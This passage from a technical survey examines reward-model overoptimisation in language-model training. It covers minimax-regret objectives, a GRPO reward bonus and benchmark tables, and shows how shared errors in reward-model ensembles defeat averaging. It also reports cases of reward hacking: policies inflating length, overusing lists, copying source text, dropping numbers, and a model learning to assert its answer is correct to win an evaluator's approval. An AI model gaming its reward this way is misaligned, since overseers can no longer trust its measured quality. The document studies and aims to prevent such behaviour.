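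When the top response is worthless, the order reverses. The true rewards are then 0, 2 and 0, which is a distance of 3 from the proxy, so neither method's guarantee applies at a radius of 2. The reversed order also holds on the edge of the set, where the top response is worth 1. There the ordinary policy earns 1.00, the regret policy 1.25 and the worst-case-value policy 1.50.

The regret policy in this example is exactly halfway between the other two. If the proxy is either right or wrong about the top response, as in the last two columns, the ordinary policy has the highest average reward when the chance of a worthless top response is below one third, and the worst-case-value policy has the highest when it is above. The regret policy comes second in both cases, and all three tie at exactly one third.

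### What the regret guarantee leaves out

Minimax regret does not guarantee that the new policy is at least as good as the reference policy. In the three-response example from the first section, the reference policy gives the overrated third response 2% of the time and has a mean true quality of 0.74. A budget of 0.6 makes the uncertainty set large enough to contain the true reward once we align the levels. The regret policy then gives the third response 54% of the time, and its mean true quality falls to 0.60. No radius raises its quality above 0.63. If we instead used the same set to maximise the worst-case improvement over the reference policy, quality could not fall below 0.74.

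The regret guarantee still holds here, since the policy's regret against the best response is 0.30, within the bound of 0.33. However, the set weights every response equally in the error budget, so it doesn't distinguish a rare, untested response from a familiar one.

Wang and colleagues also analyse a set that weights errors by the probabilities $\mu$ of the responses in the data. If $\varepsilon$ limits the average absolute error, maximising worst-case value loses at most $2\varepsilon$ times the largest ratio $\pi_c(y)/\mu(y)$, where $\pi_c$ is the best policy under the true reward. For minimax regret, the corresponding factor is the largest value of

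$$\frac{|\beta(y)-\pi_c(y)|}{\mu(y)}$$

over all policies $\beta$ that are best for some reward in the set. This is an advantage if the plausible best policies resemble each other, because the probability they share cancels.

Comparing a policy with all its rivals is a disadvantage if one of them relies on an untested response. Suppose $\pi_c$ always gives a response that makes up half the data, while a response with a data probability of 0.0001 might be better. The factor is 2 for worst-case value and 10,000 for regret, because the regret bound requires data on every plausible rival, not just on one good policy. The bounds apply only to policies within a chosen distance of the reference policy, and a small enough distance would exclude such a rival. But if the data come from the reference policy, a policy that always gives the rare response has a KL divergence of only 9.2 from it, and the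 policies in the experiments below moved much further.

### A bonus added to GRPO

To train a language model, Wang and colleagues change only the reward in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Differentiating the worst-case regret shows that the response with the largest $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$ should receive a bonus of $\delta$ on top of its proxy reward. The bonus shifts probability towards responses that have a high proxy reward but are unlikely under the current policy.

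That response will rarely be among the 16 sampled during training. The main version of the method therefore replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation at temperature $\tau$, which spreads the bonus over many responses. The approximation error is at most $\tau\log n$, where $n$ is the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a limit of 128 tokens and the $\tau=2$ used in the experiments, this bound is about 2,900 reward units, so the guarantee for the exact solution gives no useful bound for the trained policy.

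The method estimates the bonus from the sampled group. Let $p_k$ be the probability of sampled response $k$, rescaled so that the $G$ responses in the group add up to one, and let $\tilde\delta$ be a similarly rescaled budget. The bonus is

$$\tilde\delta\,G\,w_k\,p_k,\qquad w_k\propto\frac1{p_k}\exp\Big(\frac{\hat r_k-\tilde\delta p_k}{\tau}\Big),$$

where the weights $w_k$ add up to one.

This estimate can nearly vanish when the sampled responses differ in probability. With 16 responses, equal proxy rewards, a budget of 40 and $\tau=2$, each response gets a bonus of 2.5 if all are equally likely. If one is instead 1,000 times less likely than each of the others, the formula gives the rare response a bonus of 0.04 and each of the others 0.01, because it treats the rare response as a sample from a huge number of unseen ones. If these 16 were the only possible responses, the exact smoothed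 bonuses would be 8.1 and 2.1. A 128-token response is 1,000 times less likely than another if its tokens are, on average, only about 5% less likely. If the code follows the published formula, the bonus must often have been tiny, which makes it hard to tell how far hedging explains the method's results.

### The benchmark

The policy in the experiments was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with 0.5 billion parameters. The proxy was a reward model with 184 million parameters, fine-tuned on 20,000 pairs that the gold model had labelled. The gold model was a larger reward model of the same family, and the two agreed on 85.7% of held-out pairs. Each method trained for 300 updates without a KL penalty. The table shows the highest gold reward, as a gain over the initial policy, from curves averaged over five random seeds:

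| Method | Peak gold gain | KL divergence at peak |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, smoothed bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| Worst-case regret, bonus for one sampled response | 1.17 | 29 |
| Ensemble, variance rule | 1.00 | 36 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 33 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 33 |

The best regret method gained 0.16 more than GRPO, at a smaller distance from the initial policy. At its peak, the proxy gain exceeded the gold gain by 1.10, compared with 1.53 for GRPO. But the version closest to the exact theory, which gives the whole bonus to one response, did worse than GRPO without any guard. Switching from value to regret was therefore not enough, and the improvement depends on the smoothing and the growing budget.

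The comparison with worst-case value tests only one version of that objective, which penalises a policy for concentrating on any one response, whether or not the data support it. This version also doesn't measure value relative to the reference policy. We can therefore conclude little from its poor result about the chi-squared and likelihood-based methods in earlier sections.

The ensembles were also at a disadvantage because their five members were built on small language encoders, such as MiniLM and DistilBERT, while the other methods used the stronger proxy. The ensembles' low scores may reflect these weaker reward models more than the rules for combining them.

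The regret method also had the tuning advantage mentioned earlier. Wang and colleagues tried 20 combinations of temperature and budget growth for the winning version, and the growth rate they chose was the largest they tried. They then reran the chosen setting with five seeds, which reduces the role luck could have played in the selection. They show the variation between seeds only as shaded bands on graphs, so it's hard to tell how secure the lead of 0.16 is. They also report the peak, and a developer without a gold model cannot reliably stop training there.

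The researchers repeated the comparison with two other proxies. Overoptimisation was more severe with the one that agreed with the gold model on 73.6% of pairs, while the methods performed much more alike with the one that agreed on 95.2%. Every run used the same small policy and responses of at most 128 tokens, so the results don't show whether the advantage would persist with larger models or with long responses, whose probabilities differ far more.

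## When reward models share their errors

Minimising worst-case regret, like maximising worst-case value, protects a policy only if the ambiguity set contains the true reward. A set built from several reward models can fail this condition even when the models' scores show no sign of a problem. If all the models overrate a response by the same amount, their scores for it are identical, and every reward in the set is wrong.

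### The part of the error that survives combining

Suppose that $J$ reward models use a common reward level. The score from model $j$ is then

$$r_j(x,y)=r^*(x,y)+c(x,y)+u_j(x,y).$$

Here $c$ is the shared error, and $u_j$ is the model's own error, which is zero on average and independent of the other models' errors. The mean and the minimum of the scores are

$$\frac1J\sum_j r_j=r^*+c+\frac1J\sum_j u_j,\qquad \min_j r_j=r^*+c+\min_j u_j.$$

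Adding models averages out their individual errors and lowers the minimum, but the shared error $c$ remains in both formulas. A variance penalty does not remove $c$ either, because the variance of the scores depends only on the $u_j$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains the benefit of ensembles with a bound that depends on the distance between the proxy and the true reward. With a shared error, the ensemble average converges to $r^*+c$ as models are added, so that distance never shrinks below the size of $c$.

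Suppose five models share an error that overrates some response by 2, and each also has its own normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest of the five scores is on average 0.58 below the mean, so it still overrates the response by 1.42. All five models overrate such a response in all but about one in 6,300 cases. A heavier penalty for disagreement wouldn't help, since the models disagree no more about this response than about a sound one.

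The chance that the minimum fails also depends on how much the models share their errors. If five models each overrate a response half the time, all five will overrate it 1 time in 32 if their errors are independent, and 1 time in 2 if their errors are fully shared. Even with independent errors, all five overrate about 31 of 1,000 candidates, and a search for the highest minimum tends to find them.

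For normally distributed errors with a correlation of 0.5, the chance that all $J$ models overrate a response is exactly $1/(J+1)$. Such errors can be built by drawing a random number for each model and subtracting one common random number from them all. The errors are all positive exactly when the common number is the smallest of the $J+1$ draws. Five models therefore all overrate a response 1 time in 6. A hundred models do so 1 time in 101, or for about ten of every 1,000 candidates. If their errors were independent, a hundred models would almost never all be wrong in the same direction.

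### How many models a group is worth

If each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the mean has variance

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big)=\frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}},\qquad J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

The effective number $J_{\text{eff}}$, which comes from survey statistics, is the number of independent models whose mean would be as accurate as the group's. At a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred to 1.98. The effective number cannot exceed $1/\rho$, or two in this case. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) expresses the same limit in terms of accuracy. By its formula, if each model picks the better response 84% of the time, combining any number of them at this correlation cannot raise accuracy above 92%.

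Measured correlations are not far below 0.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected from independent judges with the same individual error rates. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. On pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, the effective number of judges was 2.0.

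The mistakes are often identical, too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

The effective number describes the mean but does not determine how often the minimum fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations do not determine how often all models fail together. For example, suppose models A and B each fail half the time, independently. A third model, C, could fail exactly when A and B have the same outcome, or exactly when their outcomes differ. Every pair of models is uncorrelated in both cases, but all three fail together a quarter of the time in the first case and never in the second.

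Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas a Gaussian model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The exact ratio between these rates is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, and solving problems is a different task from scoring responses. Still, a developer who calculates the risk of a unanimous mistake from pairwise correlations will probably underestimate it.

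### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google, 2023) reports the classic experiment on shared errors in reward models. The researchers pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of text they saw. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. They combined these into two kinds of five-model ensemble. Models in the first kind had different pretraining seeds, while those in the second shared a pretrained copy and differed only in the fine-tuning seed.

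The tasks were summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR), answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that agree with their source. On held-out data, the 25 reward models for each task had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Their scores diverged on the responses that optimisation favoured. On the Reddit and assistant tasks, two models from different pretraining runs gave the highest score to different responses out of 16 more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same responses.

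With best-of-$n$ selection on TL;DR and the largest reward models, the chosen summaries beat the starting policy's at these rates:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Mean of five pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

In reinforcement learning, too, pretraining ensembles did better than fine-tuning ensembles. Neither kind helped much on the news task. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried using the minimum score and found it generally worse than the other rules, although it slightly beat the mean for smaller models on TL;DR. Hahami and colleagues explain such results by saying that the minimum discards every score but the lowest, which is wasteful when the models are few or correlated.

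Five kinds of reward hacking persisted even when the reward models had different pretraining seeds. The assistant wrote about half its answers as lists, although only 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the post. The news summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, which is an easy way to avoid contradicting the source. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction when responses are far from the training data.

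The evidence that all the reward models share an error is weaker for lists than for the other four errors. Only three of the five individual reward models produced policies that wrote lists about half the time. The ensemble in this test used the mean reward, and using the minimum instead might have limited the use of lists.

These findings are less encouraging than those of Coste and colleagues, whose cautious rules eliminated overoptimisation in some settings. One likely reason is that the same gold model labelled their data and judged their results, so a bias in the labels could not count as an error. Later comparisons have a related problem. The October 2026 version of *UMM-RM* tests a new reward model against ensembles of four seeds, using a gold model trained on the same human preferences as the proxies. If those preferences favour long answers, the gold model will probably favour them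 too. Eisenstein and colleagues observed this effect directly, detecting less reward hacking with a judge trained on the same data as the proxies than with a language model not trained on those data.

### What disagreement cannot reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what one can learn about errors from the models' scores. Let $D$ be the variance of the $J$ scores for one response. When the own errors all have the same variance, then

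$$\mathbb E[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\mathrm{Var}(u),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean})=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

Disagreement thus measures only the error that averaging reduces. Two groups of five models show how misleading it can be:

| Group | Var(c) | Var(u) | Expected disagreement | Variance of the mean's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors | 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.02 |
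| Only own errors | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The group that disagrees ten times as much has a mean that is far more accurate.

No statistic computed from the models' scores alone can identify the error they share. If we add any function $h(x,y)$ that averages zero over the candidate responses to the true reward and subtract it from every model's error, all the scores stay the same. For example, if five models score a long answer 2 and a short one 1, we can't tell from the scores whether the long answer is better by 1 or the answers are equally good and all five models overrate length. Afrin and Shihab conclude that identifying shared error requires either outside evidence about quality or additional assumptions. The same limit applies to any ambiguity set whose width depends only on the spread of an ensemble's scores.

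Likelihood sets, which use the comparisons directly, can fail in a similar way. Suppose that two answers are equally good, but one is 100 words longer and annotators choose it 57% of the time. After 100 such comparisons, a 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes the correct 50%. After 1,000, it runs from about 54% to 60%, so the set has narrowed around the annotators' bias and excludes the correct value.

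### Choosing the best of K responses

Afrin and Shihab also bound the damage from selection. In best-of-$K$ sampling with the mean score, let $z_i$ be the mean's error on response $i$, and suppose that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. For any $\lambda>0$,

$$\mathbb E\big[\max_i z_i\big]\le\frac1\lambda\log\sum_{i=1}^K\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda z_i}\big]\le\frac{\log K}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

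Minimising the right-hand side over $\lambda$ gives $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. The chosen response cannot be more overrated than the most overrated candidate, so its expected overrating is also at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. An error common to all responses to a prompt adds to the overrating but doesn't affect the choice. The chosen response is worse than the best of the $K$ responses by at most $2\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, because overrating the chosen response and underrating the best one can both contribute.

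For normal errors with a variance of 1 per model, the bounds on overrating are:

| Models | Correlation | $v$ | $K=32$ | $K=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 2.63 | 3.72 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.18 | 1.66 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.04 | 2.88 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 1.87 | 2.64 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

At a correlation of 0.5, going from five models to a hundred lowers the bound by only 8%. Increasing $K$ from 32 to 1,000 raises it by 41%.

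The bound fails for the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied. It can hold for a search that learns from earlier scores, but only if, given everything the search has learned, the error still has an average of zero and light tails. Training a policy for many steps against the same reward models may break this condition, since the training selects for responses on which those models are wrong.

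### Measuring shared error from outside

A stronger judge is the obvious outside measure, but subtracting its score from every model's score makes the judge's own errors look like errors the models share. If the judge's errors are independent with variance $\tau^2$, they inflate the estimated variance of the error in the models' mean score by exactly $\tau^2$ and leave the disagreement between models unchanged.

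Afrin and Shihab's correction uses two outside measures, which they call anchors. Subtracting each anchor from the mean gives $z-\eta_1$ and $z-\eta_2$, where $z$ is the mean's error and $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are the anchors' errors. If the three errors are independent, the covariance of these two differences equals the variance of $z$, because the other covariance terms are zero. In a simulation where the true variance of $z$ was 0.625 and the anchor noise had variance 1, the estimate was 1.626 with one anchor and 0.623 with two.

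The correction depends on the independence assumption. If both anchors overrate long answers exactly as the models do, subtracting either one removes the shared error, and the group looks accurate. The researchers confirmed the correction only on synthetic data, where they could guarantee independence. Their two real anchors, reward models built on Llama and Mistral, had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two measures of the same quality with independent errors cannot have a negative covariance, so the assumption probably fails on open-ended prompts, where outside evidence is hardest to get.

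### Audits of real reward models

In one audit, Afrin and Shihab compared a single reward model with a group of four from three families, using a separate Llama-based model as the measure of quality. Two small language models each wrote 32 responses to every prompt. The results on 200 test prompts, in standardised units, were:

| Responses from | Models | Effective number | Overrating of chosen response | Loss against best response |
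|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 (360 million parameters) | 1 | 1 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2 | 4 | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) | 1 | 1 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | 1.49 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

The four models were equivalent to about one and a half independent models. They reduced overrating by 33% and 46% but the loss in quality by only 10% and 16%, so they corrected the scores more than they improved the choices. With a single anchor, independent noise in the anchor would make the effective number of models look too low, while errors it shares with the models could make that number look too high.

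Another audit avoided this difficulty by using mathematics problems with known answers. For 44 of the 120 test problems, at least one of the 32 candidate answers was correct. The mean of five reward models selected a correct answer for 12 problems, the minimum for 13, and the best single model for 9. The mean and minimum therefore differed by only one problem. Using five models raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over the average single model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

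Afrin and Shihab also tried to compute a guaranteed limit on the error from the real data. The calculation was valid, but with 80 pairs of responses the limit was no lower than the largest error the scoring scale allows. They estimate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

### One mistake repeated across steps and prompts

Errors can also be shared across the states and prompts that a single reward model scores. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the reward is off by 0.1 at each. If the signs are random and independent, the total error is typically about 1, because independent errors grow with the square root of the number of steps. If a single cause makes the reward too high at every step, the total is 10. In general, if each step's error has standard deviation $\sigma$ and any two steps have correlation $\rho$, the total over $T$ steps has standard deviation

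$$\sigma\sqrt{T\,\big(1+(T-1)\rho\big)}.$$

A correlation of only 0.05 raises it from 1 to 2.4 in this example.

Whether an ambiguity set contains such an error depends on how the modeller sized it. In the earlier example with 100 states, a box with a half-width of 0.1 contains it. But a modeller who assumes independent errors and allows for two standard deviations will cap the total error at 2. The actual total is 10, so the true reward lies far outside the set and the guarantee no longer applies.

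A bias towards length is the usual example for language models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a strong length bias in process reward models. These models score each step of a chain of reasoning, so they can repeat the same mistake at every step. A reward model that scores only whole responses repeats it across prompts instead. If errors with a standard deviation of 1 are independent from prompt to prompt, their average over 10,000 prompts has a standard deviation of 0.01. But if rewarding length adds an error of 1 on every prompt, the average error is still 1, however many prompts the developer tests.

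### Different pretraining as a remedy

Building reward models on different base models can expose some errors they would otherwise share. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical preference data. The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships. In a run with 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. It took about 100,000 comparisons to bring the two close together, and reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed. In an ensemble built only on Llama, the members would share Llama's leaning, so comparing their scores would not reveal it.

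Other biases appear regardless of the base model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 ranking. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included an expression of doubt. But an older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected. Disagreement within an ensemble of these five might therefore reveal a length bias, but it would not reveal the bias against expressing doubt, because all five share it.

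The gains from variety also look modest. On one mix of tasks, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different providers. By the formula above, using different providers raises the largest possible effective number from 1.9 to 2.2. Pretraining several models from scratch is expensive, and variety does not correct a bias that all of them learn from the same annotators.

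### Verifiers and fresh labels

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, give the clearest evidence that a small amount of ground truth from outside the model can help. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics without giving it correct answers. The reward was the log probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct, and at first the model was its own evaluator. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then later collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to merely assert that its answer was the only logical one.

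Averaging four evaluators from different families made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Showing the evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the prompts kept accuracy stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. Such small fractions may have been enough because a log probability has no lower limit, so a few confident rejections can outweigh many small gains from a trick. The experiment covered only problems with checkable answers and tested the mean of the evaluators, not the minimum.

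For open-ended responses, the outside check has to come from people. A developer can have them rate 100 responses from the trained policy and 100 from the reference policy, then subtract each response's rating from its proxy reward. If these differences have a standard deviation of 1 within each group, the developer can estimate how much the proxy exaggerates the policy's improvement to within about ±0.28. This needs far fewer ratings than the 100,000 pairs above because it estimates the average error for one policy instead of providing a guarantee for any search, so it has to be repeated as the policy changes. Random mistakes in the ratings average out, but if the raters like long answers as much as the original annotators did, the developer will miss the proxy's bias towards length. Careful experts with time to verify facts are therefore more useful than a larger number of the same annotators.

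Disagreement between reward models is a poor guide to which responses people should check, because it misses those that all the models confidently get wrong. In a small trial by Afrin and Shihab, choosing training prompts by disagreement did not reliably beat choosing them at random.

### Sets that name the suspected bias

If a developer suspects a particular bias, the ambiguity set can include it explicitly. Let $\ell(x,y)$ be the length of a response, and suppose that the proxy may reward or penalise length by up to $\theta_{\max}$ per word:

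$$\mathcal R=\big\{\hat r-\theta\,\ell:\ |\theta|\le\theta_{\max}\big\}.$$

This set is coupled, because all responses share the same unknown $\theta$. Measured from the reference policy, the worst-case improvement is

$$\big[R(\pi,\hat r)-R(\pi_{\text{ref}},\hat r)\big]-\theta_{\max}\,\big|\bar\ell_\pi-\bar\ell_{\text{ref}}\big|,$$

where $\bar\ell$ is a policy's average length. If the proxy reward rises by 1.0 while responses grow by 200 words, and the bias may be as large as 0.3 per 100 words, the guaranteed improvement is 0.4. The set allows both signs because, as Fein and colleagues found, current reward models err in both directions. A more flexible set could let the effect of length follow a curve, like the one that *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) estimates.

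This approach works on errors that all the models share because it doesn't depend on the models disagreeing. Its weakness is that someone has to think of the bias first. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) makes the same criticism of most methods for removing biases, which handle one named feature at a time.

Correcting for one bias can also push the policy towards another. As long as a policy's responses are longer than the reference policy's, the worst case above is a length penalty. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested such a penalty while training a 3-billion-parameter model. The responses became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. This is only partial evidence about the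 set, because the set's penalty would have reversed once responses became shorter than the reference policy's.

A developer could add confidence to the set, with its own unknown weight, then flattery, and so on. Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed collection of responses cannot show whether such a correction has worked, even if every response's true reward is known. A successful correction, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can all produce the same test results, because they differ only on the responses that the newly trained policy will produce. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with the evidence needed to distinguish these outcomes. They recommend optimising against the corrected reward from at least two starting policies, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and flattery in the resulting responses.
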